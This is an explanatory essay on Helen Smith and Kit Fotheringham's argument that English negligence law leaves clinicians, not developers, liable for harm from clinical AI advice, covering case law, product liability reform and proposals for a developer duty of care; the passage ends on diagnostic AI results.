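# Helen Smith and Kit Fotheringham on liability for AI in clinical decision-making

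## The 2020 paper and the law it starts from

In August 2020 the journal *Medical Law International* published "Artificial intelligence in clinical decision-making: Rethinking liability", by Helen Smith and Kit Fotheringham. They asked who should compensate a patient harmed because a clinician followed bad advice from an AI system. Such a system is software that processes a patient's data and gives the clinician a recommendation, prediction or alert. They concluded that a court applying the negligence law of England and Wales would probably hold the clinician liable and not the developer, the company that makes and supplies the system. They thought this unfair and proposed that developers should owe patients a legal duty of care, and that developers and users should pay into a common insurance fund, which they called risk pooling.

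The article is the legal half of Smith's doctorate, which she wrote in the University of Bristol's Centre for Ethics in Medicine. Fotheringham worked in the Law School, and his university page, *Mr Kit Fotheringham*, lists a project on automated decision-making in public administration. Smith had begun with a literature review, *Clinical AI* (2020), searching nine databases and keeping 26 texts. She found no case law or legislation in England and Wales on negligence in the use of clinical AI. In the abstract of her thesis, *Artificial intelligence use in clinical decision-making* (2022), she draws two research questions from that gap: how current law would divide liability between clinicians and developers, and how to allocate ethical responsibility between them. The 2020 article addresses the first. Bristol awarded the doctorate on 27 September 2022.

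Smith and Fotheringham had no decided case to rely on, so they reasoned from the general principles of negligence to what a judge would probably do. Smith later called the analysis speculative. A lawyer writing today would be in much the same position. In its *guidance on scheme coverage and liability issues*, NHS Resolution tells the health service bodies it indemnifies against negligence claims that case law has yet to clarify the standard of care where AI tools are in use. That may change, because according to the review *Augmentation or erosion*, Sokol reported in a September 2026 opinion article that NHS Resolution had received its first claims with AI as a possible factor.

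Smith and Fotheringham returned to the subject several times. Smith's 2021 workshop paper, *Artificial Intelligence to Inform Clinical Decision Making*, presents the legal finding alongside an ethical argument. In 2022 the pair published a second article in *Medical Law International*, on remedies for defective AI aids after Brexit. Smith, Birchley and Ives made the ethical case at length in *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision-making: Rethinking personal moral responsibility*, published in *Bioethics* in 2023. In September 2024 Fotheringham and Smith published a short article in the *Future Healthcare Journal*, *Accidental injustice*, in which they restated the 2020 conclusion for medical readers and called for legislation.

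### What an injured patient has to prove

Negligence is the civil wrong of harming someone by failing to take the reasonable care one owed them. Judges made most of this law case by case, and the usual remedy is money, called damages. The National Audit Office, in *Costs of clinical negligence* (2025), defines clinical negligence as a breach of a legal duty of care that directly caused harm to the patient. Lawyers split that definition into four elements: duty, breach, causation and damage.

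Suppose a woman comes to an emergency department with an infected hand, and no AI is involved in her care. Her notes record a severe allergy to penicillin, but the doctor prescribes it without opening them, and she spends a week in intensive care.

She can easily establish duty, because a doctor who takes on a patient owes that patient reasonable care. For breach, she must show that the doctor fell below the legal standard of care, and a competent doctor would have checked for allergies before prescribing. Causation depends on what would have happened if the doctor had not made the mistake. If the infection would have put her in intensive care whatever drug she took, her claim for that week fails, however careless the doctor was. Damage means actual harm, so she would have no claim if she had swallowed the penicillin and by luck had no reaction.

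Berz (2026) explains in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that the claimant must prove both breach and causation on the balance of probabilities, that is, as more likely than not. Many medical claims fail at this point because clinical decisions are complex and the doctor knows far more than the patient about how they were made. Judges once eased this difficulty by shifting the burden of proof to hospitals with superior knowledge, but later decisions limited that approach.

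Courts relax the causation requirement in some cases. When several people each breach a duty and contribute to a single injury, but no one contribution was necessary or sufficient to cause it, a claimant may succeed by showing that a breach "materially contributed" to the damage. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) notes that courts already apply this principle in clinical negligence. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, whose barristers draft influential but non-binding statements on English law and new technology, concluded in July 2026 that nothing in principle prevents courts from applying it in AI cases.

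### When courts recognise a new duty

A doctor's duty of care to a patient is settled law. Whether a duty exists is harder to decide when a claimant sues someone whom no court has yet placed under a duty to people like her. Since the House of Lords decided *Caparo Industries v Dickman* in 1990, courts have usually applied a three-part test. The harm must have been reasonably foreseeable. The parties must have been in a relationship of proximity, which in law means a connection close enough that one of them ought to have had the other in mind. It must also be "fair, just and reasonable" to impose the duty, and here judges weigh the wider consequences of doing so.

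Suppose a hospital doctor diagnoses epilepsy in a bus driver and forgets to tell him to stop driving. A month later he has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The doctor owed the driver a duty, but did she also owe one to the cyclist? The crash was clearly foreseeable. Proximity is much more doubtful, because she had never met the cyclist and could not have distinguished him from anyone else on the road. On fairness, a judge would consider how serious the injury was and how easily she could have given a warning, but also the prospect of doctors owing duties to an unlimited public.

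In *Robinson v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police* (2018) the Supreme Court told judges to start from established categories of duty rather than work through these questions afresh in every case. In a novel case, it told them to move by small steps and by analogy. Fotheringham and Smith similarly argue that the common law grows incrementally, and that judges cannot radically rewrite the criteria for negligence to regulate a new technology such as AI.

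The formula matters to the 2020 paper because a developer has usually never met the person who gets hurt, just as the doctor had never met the cyclist. The duty that Smith and Fotheringham propose for developers would have to satisfy the formula, unless a court treated the developer as a manufacturer, whose duty of care is long established. They also use the formula's wording. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, cite them as arguing that it is not "fair, just and reasonable" to make clinicians the sole focus of liability.

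### Bolam and Bolitho: how much care is enough

A doctor can make the wrong choice without being negligent, because the law imposes liability only for unreasonable choices. Courts judge reasonableness objectively, by comparing the doctor with an ordinary skilled member of the profession, even if the doctor is inexperienced. A judge with no medical training then has to decide what such a person would have done.

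The method for judging whether a doctor was negligent comes from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). Staff gave a patient electro-convulsive therapy without relaxant drugs or manual restraint, and the convulsions injured him severely. Medical practice on these precautions varied at the time, and the court found no negligence. Under the resulting rule, doctors are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper, even if most doctors disagree with it.

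If the notes in the penicillin case had recorded only a vague childhood rash, and respectable specialists had been willing to prescribe penicillin to a patient with that history, the doctor could have defended herself by calling them as witnesses.

One worry about *Bolam* is that a profession could set its own standard and keep it low. *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) gave the court the final decision. The case concerned a child who died after doctors did not insert a breathing tube. The defendants won, as in *Bolam*, but the House of Lords held that the professional opinion supporting a doctor must have a logical and defensible basis. Lord Browne-Wilkinson added that experts who call a practice reasonable must have weighed its risks against its benefits. On Berz's reading, he thought the word "responsible" in *Bolam* had always implied this. An expert who defended prescribing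 antibiotics without opening the notes by saying that everyone does so on a busy night would fail this test.

In practice, judgments of reasonable care increasingly depend on official guidance. A doctor who follows the clinical guidelines that the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) publishes for the health service will ordinarily have strong evidence of reasonable care, unless the guideline is demonstrably flawed. Doctors need to explain any departure from established protocols. Under a separate rule, they must also warn patients of any risk that a reasonable person would consider significant.

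AI has not displaced these two cases. NHS Resolution tells its members that the law on breach still centres on them, and Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) draws the same conclusion from the Taskforce's work. They are difficult to apply to AI, though, because *Bolam* presupposes a body of practice to consult. Clinicians have taken up AI systems so unevenly that, according to *Augmentation or erosion*, using one is not yet customary and declining to is not yet negligent.

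### Who pays when an employee is at fault

The woman with the allergy would rarely expect the doctor to pay her personally. Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for an employee's negligence if the wrong is closely connected with the job, even if the employer did nothing wrong itself. If the doctor worked for the hospital and prescribed the drug during a shift, the hospital owes the damages.

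The woman must still establish the doctor's negligence first, because the hospital's liability depends on it. Lawton and colleagues stress that even when the employer pays, it does so because the clinician was found to be at fault. In the health service, the money comes from public funds. The National Audit Office explains that NHS services are liable for clinical negligence and must pay both the compensation and the claimant's legal fees when a claim succeeds. Smith and colleagues accept that individual clinicians will not usually have to pay. So Smith and Fotheringham's prediction that clinicians will bear liability is generally best read as meaning that a named clinician will be found at fault and their employer will pay.

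A hospital can be vicariously liable for a member of staff who uses an AI system negligently, but not for the system itself, which has no legal personality and cannot commit a tort. Hospitals also owe patients some duties of their own. They may be liable for poor training or other organisational failures, and they have a "non-delegable" duty to treat patients safely, which they cannot discharge by handing the task to somebody else. In its final statement, as summarised by Mishcon de Reya, the Taskforce considers a hospital likely to be liable under that duty when AI causes the kind of harm the hospital had to guard against, even if the hospital was not negligent in allowing its use. This qualifies the 2020 forecast, because it gives some patients a route to compensation without having to prove that a clinician was careless.

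### Software that advises and a human who decides

All of this assumes the kind of system that Smith and colleagues describe, which takes in data and advises the attending clinician, and need not have any contact with the patient. Their recurring example is Watson for Oncology, IBM's cancer-treatment adviser, which examined a patient's medical record, worked out the available options and gave the doctor a ranked list of treatments. It was attractive because it could process more information than any clinician, work faster and stay up to date with the research.

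An unnamed executive consultant at IBM told the researchers Hengstler, Enkel and Duelli, for a study published in 2016, that "Watson does not make decisions on what a doctor should do", only recommendations. Smith gives this remark a good deal of weight, reading it as the developer setting out how clinicians are to treat its product's advice and so making them responsible for the result. One consultant's remark is weak evidence of how an industry behaves, but the division of labour it describes is common. Lawton and colleagues call it the standard model of AI-supported decisions. In their example, software reads a diabetic patient's coded records and recommends starting insulin, and the clinician either accepts the recommendation or makes a different decision. Developers have a commercial reason to build systems this way, since regulatory approval is cheaper and quicker for a tool that supports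 clinicians than for one that makes diagnoses. NHS England's guidance requires a healthcare professional to take the final decision.

In 2023, Smith, Birchley and Ives wrote that such systems were still not common in healthcare. By March 2026, Berz was describing their use in the health service as no longer experimental, with software helping to read prostate scans and assess strokes from brain images.

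How much a doctor contributes to a decision made with AI depends on what the doctor knows. In 2017 Casey Ross and Ike Swetlitz reported for the health news site STAT that generalist doctors at a hospital in Mongolia, who had little or no training in cancer care, followed Watson's suggestions almost 100 per cent of the time. An oncologist in South Korea told them that Watson would sometimes recommend a taxane, a type of chemotherapy drug, for a patient whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes, and support the advice with a study of patients whose cancer had. He knew enough to notice the mismatch, but he could not get Watson to explain it.

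## Why a patient's claim tends to end with the clinician

In *Where Does Responsibility Lie?* (2022), Prictor, of Melbourne Law School, follows one such claim in detail. She adapted the facts from an American case report.

A hospital uses software that recommends prescriptions. The software relies on an outside drug database that sorts certain blood-pressure medicines into alpha-blockers, beta-blockers and medicines with both effects. The engineer who writes one of the alerts wrongly assumes that the dual-effect medicines also appear in the other two groups, and nobody else tests the alert before release. A doctor later puts a heart attack patient on a dual-effect medicine. Guidelines recommend a beta-blocker after a heart attack, and the software does not count the medicine he already takes as one, so just before he goes home, an alert recommends adding one. A clinician follows the alert.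 The patient leaves hospital on two beta-blockers and dies of an overdose three days later.

### The claim against the clinician

The clinician clearly owed the patient a duty of care, so the argument would be about breach. A court would ask whether the clinician should have checked the medication record instead of relying on the alert alone. It would weigh the likelihood of a software fault, and the harm it could do, against the effort of checking the record or asking a pharmacist. Checking a record takes very little effort, and faults are common. In one survey that Prictor cites, 93 per cent of chief medical information officers reported at least one malfunction in these systems. This evidence hurts the clinician because it makes trusting the software harder to justify.

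The clinician could call other doctors to testify that relying on the software is accepted practice. Prictor thinks it unlikely that respected practitioners would defend absolute reliance on a tool built to support someone else's decision. She concludes that a court would probably find a breach, and that blaming the faulty software is unlikely to work as a defence. She calls it alarming that clinicians have to be on guard against a system their hospital installed to help them.

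Prictor writes about Australian law, which has its own statutes on professional negligence and its own test for new duties of care. She cites Smith and Fotheringham and reaches much the same result on negligence. Her agreement suggests that their forecast does not depend on anything peculiar to English law, though she is one scholar reasoning about a hypothetical case. She does not analyse the hospital's liability.

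### Suing the developer for negligence

The estate could also sue the developer, or sue it instead. No court has established that a medical software developer owes patients a duty of care. The estate's lawyers would probably begin with *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), in which the House of Lords held that a manufacturer of ginger beer could owe a duty to the person who drank it. Prictor expects a court to distinguish that case because the software's intended user is the clinician, not the patient. The estate would then have to argue for a new duty, and she sees proximity as the main difficulty.

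In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published its final statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the Taskforce thinks the developer of a narrowly targeted tool, such as one for reading scans, may owe a duty, but only if it knew or should have known that errors were likely, that radiologists would find them difficult to detect and that they would cause harm. Enyo Law's *Liability in the age of AI* gives a stronger version of the Taskforce's view, that such a developer is likely in many circumstances to be liable for foreseeable harm. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports that the Taskforce also thinks a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input.

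All this is less favourable to developers than the 2020 forecast, but it would not obviously help the estate in Prictor's case. The alert was wrong in a way that anyone who opened the medication record could have noticed, and the system left the decision to a human.

If the estate did establish a duty, breach would be fairly easy to show, because the developer had neither tested the alert properly nor warned clinicians against relying on it completely. The developer's best response would be to blame the clinician, which the law allows in two ways.

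One is the defence of intermediate examination, which also comes from *Donoghue*. The ginger beer bottle was opaque, so nobody could have seen the decomposed snail inside. If someone between the manufacturer and the drinker could have inspected the contents, the manufacturer might have escaped liability. A software developer would have to show that it reasonably expected the clinician to catch errors, since an opportunity to catch them is not enough. Prictor thinks that the defence would probably fail on the facts she considers, but that suitable warnings would have made it much stronger. A developer could therefore improve its legal position by telling clinicians not to rely on its product, even if they don't have time to check every alert.

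The developer could also argue that the prescription was a *novus actus interveniens*, a later act by someone else that breaks the chain of causation between the first wrong and the harm. Prictor discusses this argument for a different claim, where the clinician sues the developer for the psychiatric harm of having caused a death, but her reasoning also applies to the patient's claim. She accepts that the argument fits the view that responsibility belongs with the clinician. Yet she doubts that the clinician's act was entirely "voluntary" or "causally independent", because the alert prompted it. She relies on an Australian judge, Chief Justice Mason, who thought it senseless to treat someone's later negligence as breaking the chain when the defendant's own wrong had created the risk of that negligence. A clinician who follows a wrong alert fits that description closely. She leaves the point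 open, because under the Victorian statute liability also depends on whether it is appropriate to extend it that far.

On these facts, the *novus actus* argument seems weaker than the objection about duty. It would be stronger against a clinician who had ignored an explicit warning or used the software for something it was not built to do. A developer also could not easily argue that its own system was the intervening actor. Mandagere (2026) explains in *You could be liable for not using AI* that the Taskforce compares an autonomous AI system to a child, whose acts do not usually break the chain of causation even when they are deliberate.

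### Proving what went wrong

The fault Prictor describes is an ordinary programming mistake that an expert could find by reading the code. Many newer systems learn their rules from data, and even their developers may be unable to explain why a particular output was wrong. Mandagere notes that a negligence claim may fail altogether if a reasonable programmer would have found it difficult to predict how the system would fail. Courts would probably focus on what data the developer used and how it tested the results.

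The Taskforce thinks courts can deal with many of the gaps in the evidence. Experts may be able to rerun a system with different inputs. If a defendant's breach of duty made the facts hard to prove, a judge may view the claimant's evidence generously and the defendant's critically. The Court of Appeal took this approach in *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), where an employer had failed to carry out mandatory noise assessments. Where science cannot settle the question, the Taskforce points to *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), in which it was enough that the defendant had materially increased the risk of the injury.

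Berz is more cautious about how far such principles go. In *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan*, a court declined to draw the inference the claimant wanted from a missing call log because nobody had a duty to keep it. A patient complaining that a hospital or developer did not save an AI system's outputs would therefore be in a much better position if a rule required them to do so. Berz also doubts that an AI error can "speak for itself" as evidence of carelessness, since even validated systems produce some false positives and false negatives.

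The claim against the clinician avoids most of this. The estate needs to show only that a competent clinician would have checked the record and that the check would have prevented the second prescription. It does not have to explain the software. Proof is harder when the claim is that the clinician misused an AI system, because the claimant must then show what proper use would have produced, as Clyde & Co point out.

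### Software as a defective product

Product liability looks like a better route. A producer is liable for injury that its defective product causes, even if it took every reasonable care, and the patient needs no prior relationship with the producer. Prictor considers this the estate's clearest way to claim against the developer under Australian law. An Australian adjudicator treated software as "goods" in 2014, and under the statute goods are defective if they are less safe than people are generally entitled to expect. The estate would still have to prove that the defect caused the death.

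In England the same estate would have trouble at an earlier stage. Software supplied without hardware appears not to count as a product under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which implemented a 1985 European directive. Clyde & Co suggest that radiology equipment with built-in AI might fall within the Act, while a chatbot that a clinician consults might not. A patient's rights may depend on whether the hospital bought the program inside a machine or downloaded it. Even where the Act applies, Lawton and colleagues note that courts assess the defect as of the time of supply, which leaves out later updates and anything the system learns in use. They also note that producers have a defence if scientific knowledge at the time did not allow them to discover the defect. Smith and Fotheringham's 2022 article on remedies for defective AI aids addresses this part of the problem.

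Doctors' organisations have begun to press for a change in the law. In June 2026 Medical Protection's *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026) called for legislation to classify AI systems as products subject to strict liability. Medical Protection helps doctors defend claims, so it has an interest in moving liability elsewhere. The paper gives two invented examples. In one, a GP follows an AI recommendation to raise a patient's dose of warfarin, a blood-thinning drug, soon after the patient has had diarrhoea and vomiting, and the patient suffers a serious bleed. In the other, an AI system finds nothing on a chest X-ray, and the radiologist, reassured by this, misses a lung cancer. Medical Protection argues that the developer should share liability in both cases.

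The European Union has already made a change of this kind. Its new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, including standalone AI systems, and takes account of updates and learning after sale. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, courts may presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, provided this is at least probable. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law. It does not bind Great Britain, but EU product liability law continues to apply in Northern Ireland under the post-Brexit arrangements. CMS's *Product Liability reform* states that Northern Ireland will transpose the Directive by the December 2026 deadline, while Medical Protection expects it to apply there even if Westminster does nothing. Patients in Northern Ireland may therefore soon have a claim against a developer that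 patients in Great Britain lack.

Great Britain is moving more slowly in the same direction. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, called the 1987 Act "no longer fit for purpose" in its *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025), partly because of AI. It opened a consultation on 8 October 2026 that runs until 14 January 2027. According to its *Product liability* page, the Commission provisionally proposes defining products to include software and AI systems, however the buyer receives them. It also proposes a presumption of defect, which the producer could rebut, for cases with exceptional difficulties of evidence. It would keep the existing defences but update them. The Commission expects to make its final recommendations in late 2027, and Parliament would then have to act for them to take effect.

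If these proposals became law, the estate of Prictor's patient would have a realistic claim in England. It could argue that an alert recommending a second beta blocker to someone already taking one is not as safe as people are entitled to expect. It would not matter that the developer had no relationship with him. For now, the law remains much as Smith and Fotheringham described it.

### Getting the money back

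A hospital that has paid a patient may try to recover part of the money from the developer. The Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 allows a party held liable to claim a share from anyone else who is liable for the same damage. But if the developer owed the patient no duty and its software is not a product, the developer is not liable to the patient, so the hospital cannot claim a contribution. The hospital therefore faces most of the obstacles that led the patient to sue the clinician. Lawton and colleagues add that the developer's contract may exclude any right to contribution.

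A contract can also help the hospital if it includes an indemnity, in which the developer promises to cover specified losses. An indemnity does not depend on whether the developer owed the patient anything, and Clyde & Co advise healthcare providers to insist on strong ones when they buy AI systems. Developers have reason to resist, because many build their products on general-purpose models from larger companies. A&O Shearman describe these developers as a "squeezed middle" that may be unable to pass its own liability on to those companies. How much a hospital recovers may therefore depend largely on its bargaining power when it signed the contract.

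Contribution and indemnity also leave the finding of fault against the clinician in place, because they move money between institutions after the patient has established negligence. A clinician could sue the developer for her own losses, most plausibly in contract or under consumer law, but Prictor warns that any award might be very small.

### Clinicians as liability sinks

Lawton and colleagues argue that clinicians risk becoming "liability sinks", who absorb legal responsibility for recommendations over which they have little control, much as a heat sink draws unwanted heat out of a machine. The clinician in their diabetes example may not know that the system is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds, and its advice may lead her to doubt her own judgment. They compare her to the driver of a partly automated car. They report that in many Tesla collisions Autopilot gave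 up control less than a second before impact, too late for the driver to do anything useful, yet the driver would probably be liable in a country with fault-based rules.

Lawton and colleagues' explanation is partly about the choices claimants make. A claim against the clinician needs less evidence than one against a developer, does not require extensive proof of causation, and brings in an employer who can afford to pay. A sensible lawyer would usually advise the patient to bring that claim even if everyone agreed that the software was at fault. This account of what litigants are likely to do is persuasive, though it rests on legal reasoning rather than figures on actual claims. Lawton, who heads clinical AI at Bradford's hospitals, declared being "a potential liability sink" as a competing interest.

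The metaphor fits some clinicians better than others. An NHS doctor bears the finding of fault and the strain of the case but rarely pays the cost. Medical Protection's *"Widening gulf" between AI and the law* (2026) draws attention to clinicians in private practice, who pay for their own insurance or indemnity.

### When following the advice was reasonable

So far the clinician has lost because a simple check would have revealed the error. Berz considers a harder case, in which an AI tool designed for the early detection of neurological tumours fails to flag a brain tumour. The clinician does not investigate further, and by the time anyone finds the tumour the harm is irreversible. Berz argues that relying on the tool was *prima facie* reasonable if a body such as NICE had endorsed it. The clinician would then start with a good defence, which the patient would have to undermine.

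A patient may be able to weaken the defence by showing that the clinician ignored limits in the guidance or the manual, used the tool outside its intended scope, or relied on it for a patient group in which it had not been validated, or that other clinical evidence contradicted the output. Berz thinks the clinician may have a duty to investigate further when the consequences could be grave and the system gives no discernible reason for its result. But if an examination or a laboratory test independently supports the result, the clinician can reasonably rely on it even if nobody can explain how the system reached it.

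Official endorsement of the tool would probably not have protected the clinician in Prictor's case, because the medication record contradicted the alert. The GP who raised the warfarin dose would also struggle to defend herself, since she knew about a recent illness of a kind that can change how the drug works. The radiologist would too, because a later review of the X-ray found an abnormality that should have prompted further investigation. When a tool is officially endorsed, Berz's argument therefore undermines the 2020 prediction only for errors that a careful clinician would have missed. Her analysis also excludes generative AI, so it offers little support to a doctor who has relied on a chatbot.

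A patient receives no compensation from a clinician who successfully defends the claim. Clyde & Co describe the more difficult scenario as one in which the clinician acted reasonably, the AI was wrong, and the negligence claim fails because there was no breach. The patient must then seek compensation from the developer. The Taskforce's view of developers' duties depends on errors being hard for clinicians to detect, so the facts that excuse the clinician may also place the developer under a duty. But a developer that had tested its product properly would have a defence too, and the patient might be unable to prove negligence against anyone.

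The hospital's non-delegable duty could fill this gap. The Taskforce thinks this duty can make a trust liable even when nobody there was careless. It added this view to its statement recently. Mills & Reeve note that the consultation draft covered only vicarious liability, not non-delegable duties.

Clinicians also worry about rejecting AI advice that turns out to have been right, and Medical Protection fears that they will face allegations of negligence for doing so. The Taskforce gives this fear some support with its example of a radiologist who fails to use an effective system for finding tumours. Berz denies that doctors have any general duty to follow AI advice, however accurate a system is on average. In her view, such a duty could arise only if the system has regulatory approval and institutional endorsement, suits the patient, and produces a result that the clinician can interpret.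 Even then, a doctor could depart from the advice for a good clinical reason.

A recent High Court decision that did not involve AI supports the same conclusion. In *Paul v The Royal Wolverhampton NHS Trust*, Bolton (2026) reports that the judge dismissed a widow's claim over the treatment of her husband's heart condition. Bolton, whose firm acted for the trust, concludes that guidelines inform clinical judgment but do not replace it. This supports Berz's defence but also limits it, because a doctor who follows NICE guidance about an AI system without thinking about the patient has not exercised much judgment.

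As of early December 2026, there appears to be no reported English judgment on a clinician's reliance on AI advice. When the Taskforce published its statement in July, 4 Pump Court's *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) observed that few cases about harm from AI of any kind had reached the courts. But Melton writes in *The NHS, healthtech and legal risk* that patients are already suing NHS trusts over harm they attribute to technical failures in AI.

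## The case for giving developers a duty of care to patients

Smith and Fotheringham's main complaint about this state of the law is that it treats clinicians unfairly. "We don't think that's on", Fotheringham and Smith wrote in 2024. Their reasons, with those that Smith and colleagues gave in *Bioethics* in 2023, amount to the following argument:

1. A developer chooses to build a system in order to influence patients' care.
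2. The developer can foresee that the system will sometimes give harmful advice and that some clinicians will follow it.
3. The clinician often cannot tell that the advice is wrong.
4. Anyone who freely creates a foreseeable risk of harm should bear part of the responsibility for it, unless someone else can reliably prevent the harm.
5. Therefore it is not "fair, just and reasonable" for liability to rest on the clinician alone.

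Premise 4 is implicit in their work, but the conclusion does not follow without it. Premise 3 is the most open to dispute.

Even if all the premises are true, they do not establish that developers owe patients a duty of care. A court deciding whether a new duty would be fair, just and reasonable considers the party who would owe it, here the developer. A judge could agree that clinicians are treated unfairly and still find no sufficient connection between a software company and a patient it has never met.

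According to Prictor, Smith and Fotheringham argue that processing a particular patient's data creates a relationship between developer and patient from which a duty of care can arise, since harm to that patient is reasonably foreseeable. The argument has some force, because the system gives advice about one identifiable person, whereas the cyclist whom the bus driver injured could have been anyone. Prictor accepts that the use of patient data could undermine a developer's claim to have no relationship with the patient. But the software does the processing, and if it runs on the hospital's computers, the developer may never see the record. Foreseeability also cannot make up for a weak relationship, because English courts treat foreseeability and proximity as separate requirements.

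### Responsibility before and after the harm

Smith and colleagues make the moral case without relying on the law of negligence. They distinguish prospective responsibility, such as a clinician's duty to look after a patient, from retrospective responsibility, which is accountability for harm caused by falling below a standard. The clinical professions enforce both through codes of conduct and through hearings that can end a career. Developers have no comparable professional duty and no professional regulator.

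A company that builds a system to affect clinical decisions intends to affect patients. Smith and colleagues argue that it should therefore accept the same kind of prospective responsibility as a clinician. Following earlier work by Fuscaldo, they hold that an agent is retrospectively responsible only if it acted voluntarily and the consequences were reasonably foreseeable.

Developers easily meet the first condition, because nobody forces them to sell clinical software. Clinicians may have less freedom than developers. Smith and colleagues imagine a case in which NICE has approved a system, the hospital has bought it, the clinician's insurer expects her to use it and the patient has asked for it. She could still refuse, but she would be under pressure to use it.

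Foreseeability is less straightforward, because nobody can predict every output of a system that learns from data. Smith and colleagues reply that unpredictable errors are "foreseeably unforeseeable", meaning that the developer knows some will occur even if it cannot know which. On its own, this argument would make foreseeability very easy to establish, since every developer knows that software goes wrong. But developers would not be automatically liable in negligence, because the patient would still have to show that the developer had failed to take reasonable precautions.

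Their main example comes from research by Caruana and others on a system for predicting which pneumonia patients would die. The system learned that asthma lowered the risk. Asthmatic patients in the data had died less often, but only because hospitals had sent them to intensive care. Nobody deployed the system, but if a hospital had relied on it during a busy winter, a clinician might have sent home a patient who needed critical care.

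This is good evidence for premise 2, because a developer that reviewed its data with a clinician could have found the problem. But it is poor evidence for premise 3, because doctors know that an asthmatic with pneumonia needs aggressive treatment. Smith and colleagues accept that the clinician in their example should have known to escalate care, and they would hold both the clinician and the developer responsible.

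Under the proposed duty, a developer would have to identify how its system might harm patients, then reduce each risk or explain why it was too small to need action. A developer that did this well might protect itself from blame, but failing to look for risks would be no defence, because the test is what a diligent developer would have foreseen. Warning users would reduce the developer's responsibility but not remove it, since the developer knows that clinicians will not always stop a harmful recommendation. Smith and colleagues would hold the company collectively responsible, because tracing a harmful recommendation to one engineer would be nearly impossible. The clinician's share of responsibility would vary by case, ideally under criteria that the parties had agreed before anyone used the system.

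### The moral crumple zone

Smith and colleagues describe the clinician's current position as a "moral crumple zone". Madeleine Elish coined the term by analogy with a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In a partly automated system, the nearest human takes the blame for a failure that others helped to cause, which protects the system and the company behind it. The idea is similar to the "liability sink" but covers moral blame as well as legal liability.

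A company protected from patients' claims has less reason to be careful. Fotheringham and Smith point out that developers profit if a product succeeds but do not share the risk if it fails. Smith and colleagues add that some companies will knowingly sell a flawed product when paying claims is cheaper than fixing it. Selling a flawed product costs a company even less if patients cannot bring claims.

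Smith and colleagues go too far in suggesting that developers have no incentive to improve their systems beyond what profit requires. Hospitals can refuse to buy a bad product, and medical device regulators can intervene. But in Australia, the presence of a clinician helps to protect developers from the regulator as well as from patients' lawyers. Prictor explains that in 2021 the Australian regulator exempted some decision-support software from registration, provided that it only makes or supports recommendations to a health professional, does not analyse medical images or signals, and is not meant to replace clinical judgement. Developers of exempt software must still meet safety principles, and a breach that leads to injury can bring up to five years in prison, but they largely assess their own compliance.

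### When the employer pays

Individual clinicians rarely pay damages themselves, because their employers are vicariously liable. One could therefore object that if the patient is compensated and the clinician loses no money, it may not matter much whom the court finds at fault. Smith and colleagues reply that a lawsuit harms a clinician professionally and personally even if she pays nothing, and that the developer's incentives are the same whether the clinician or her hospital pays.

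Interviews with doctors give some idea of the non-financial burden. In *It's still 100% on me*, Mansi, Kim and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 physicians in the United States, from first-year residents to senior clinicians, for about an hour each on average. They interviewed nine in a first round and ten in a second. Each physician imagined being the attending physician at a large hospital and choosing a patient's drug dose with help from an AI tool. The researchers showed them a mock screen with a recommendation and several kinds of explanation, and asked them to think aloud about how they would use it.

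The physicians assumed they would be held responsible for the outcome. One said that if the tool missed something really important, the physician and not the developer would be responsible for "killing a patient". They also worried that opening a recommendation or ticking a feedback box might create a record that a patient's lawyer could use, and several said they would be wary of doing either. One physician would report a fault by emailing the medical director instead of using the tool's feedback feature. This adds to the incentive argument, because developers will learn less about their errors if clinicians are afraid to report them.

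The study is small, and the researchers recruited partly through their own contacts. The tool was imaginary, and American physicians' fears about malpractice may not carry over to NHS staff, whose employers pay the damages. The physicians also didn't generally complain that it was unfair to hold them responsible for prescribing. One of them objected instead, saying "That's not my job," to an additional duty to find the tool's errors on behalf of less careful colleagues.

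A developer's duty also may not relieve this burden much. If a patient sued both parties, the clinician would still have to defend her conduct in court. The point about incentives still defeats the objection, because vicarious liability protects the clinician's finances but gives the developer no reason to test its product.

### Whether clinicians can catch the errors

A more serious objection is that the clinician is in charge so that someone will catch bad advice. Doctors have always had to weigh what colleagues tell them, and they are responsible if they act on a colleague's bad advice. Smith and colleagues reply that a doctor can ask a colleague for reasons, whereas many AI systems give no useful explanation of their advice. A system that keeps learning might also give different advice tomorrow about a patient whose condition had not changed.

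They add that a hospital buys such a system because it can find things that clinicians cannot. The clinician hears that the system is better than she is and that she must check its work. On this account, she is at fault if she follows bad advice or rejects good advice, and she cannot tell which advice is good. This is too bleak as a description of the law, because negligence law excuses reasonable mistakes, but it fairly describes her practical difficulty if the system really does outperform her.

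Microsoft published strong evidence on that point in *Science* in October 2026. Its system, MAI-DxO, directs an AI model to act as a panel of doctors working on a case together. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* describes how the researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step exercises to build the test. The doctor or AI system starts with a short summary and must ask a second model for each further finding. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), MAI-DxO first chooses what to ask about the patient's history and then which tests to order, revising its hypotheses as it goes.

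Microsoft AI announced the results in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). Park (2026) reported in the Korean article *Better than a doctor* that MAI-DxO diagnosed 83 per cent of the cases correctly. Generalist physicians correctly diagnosed 22 per cent unaided and 36 per cent with textbooks and internet searches. On a separate set of cases from American emergency departments, the system scored 80 per cent and the physicians 47 per cent.

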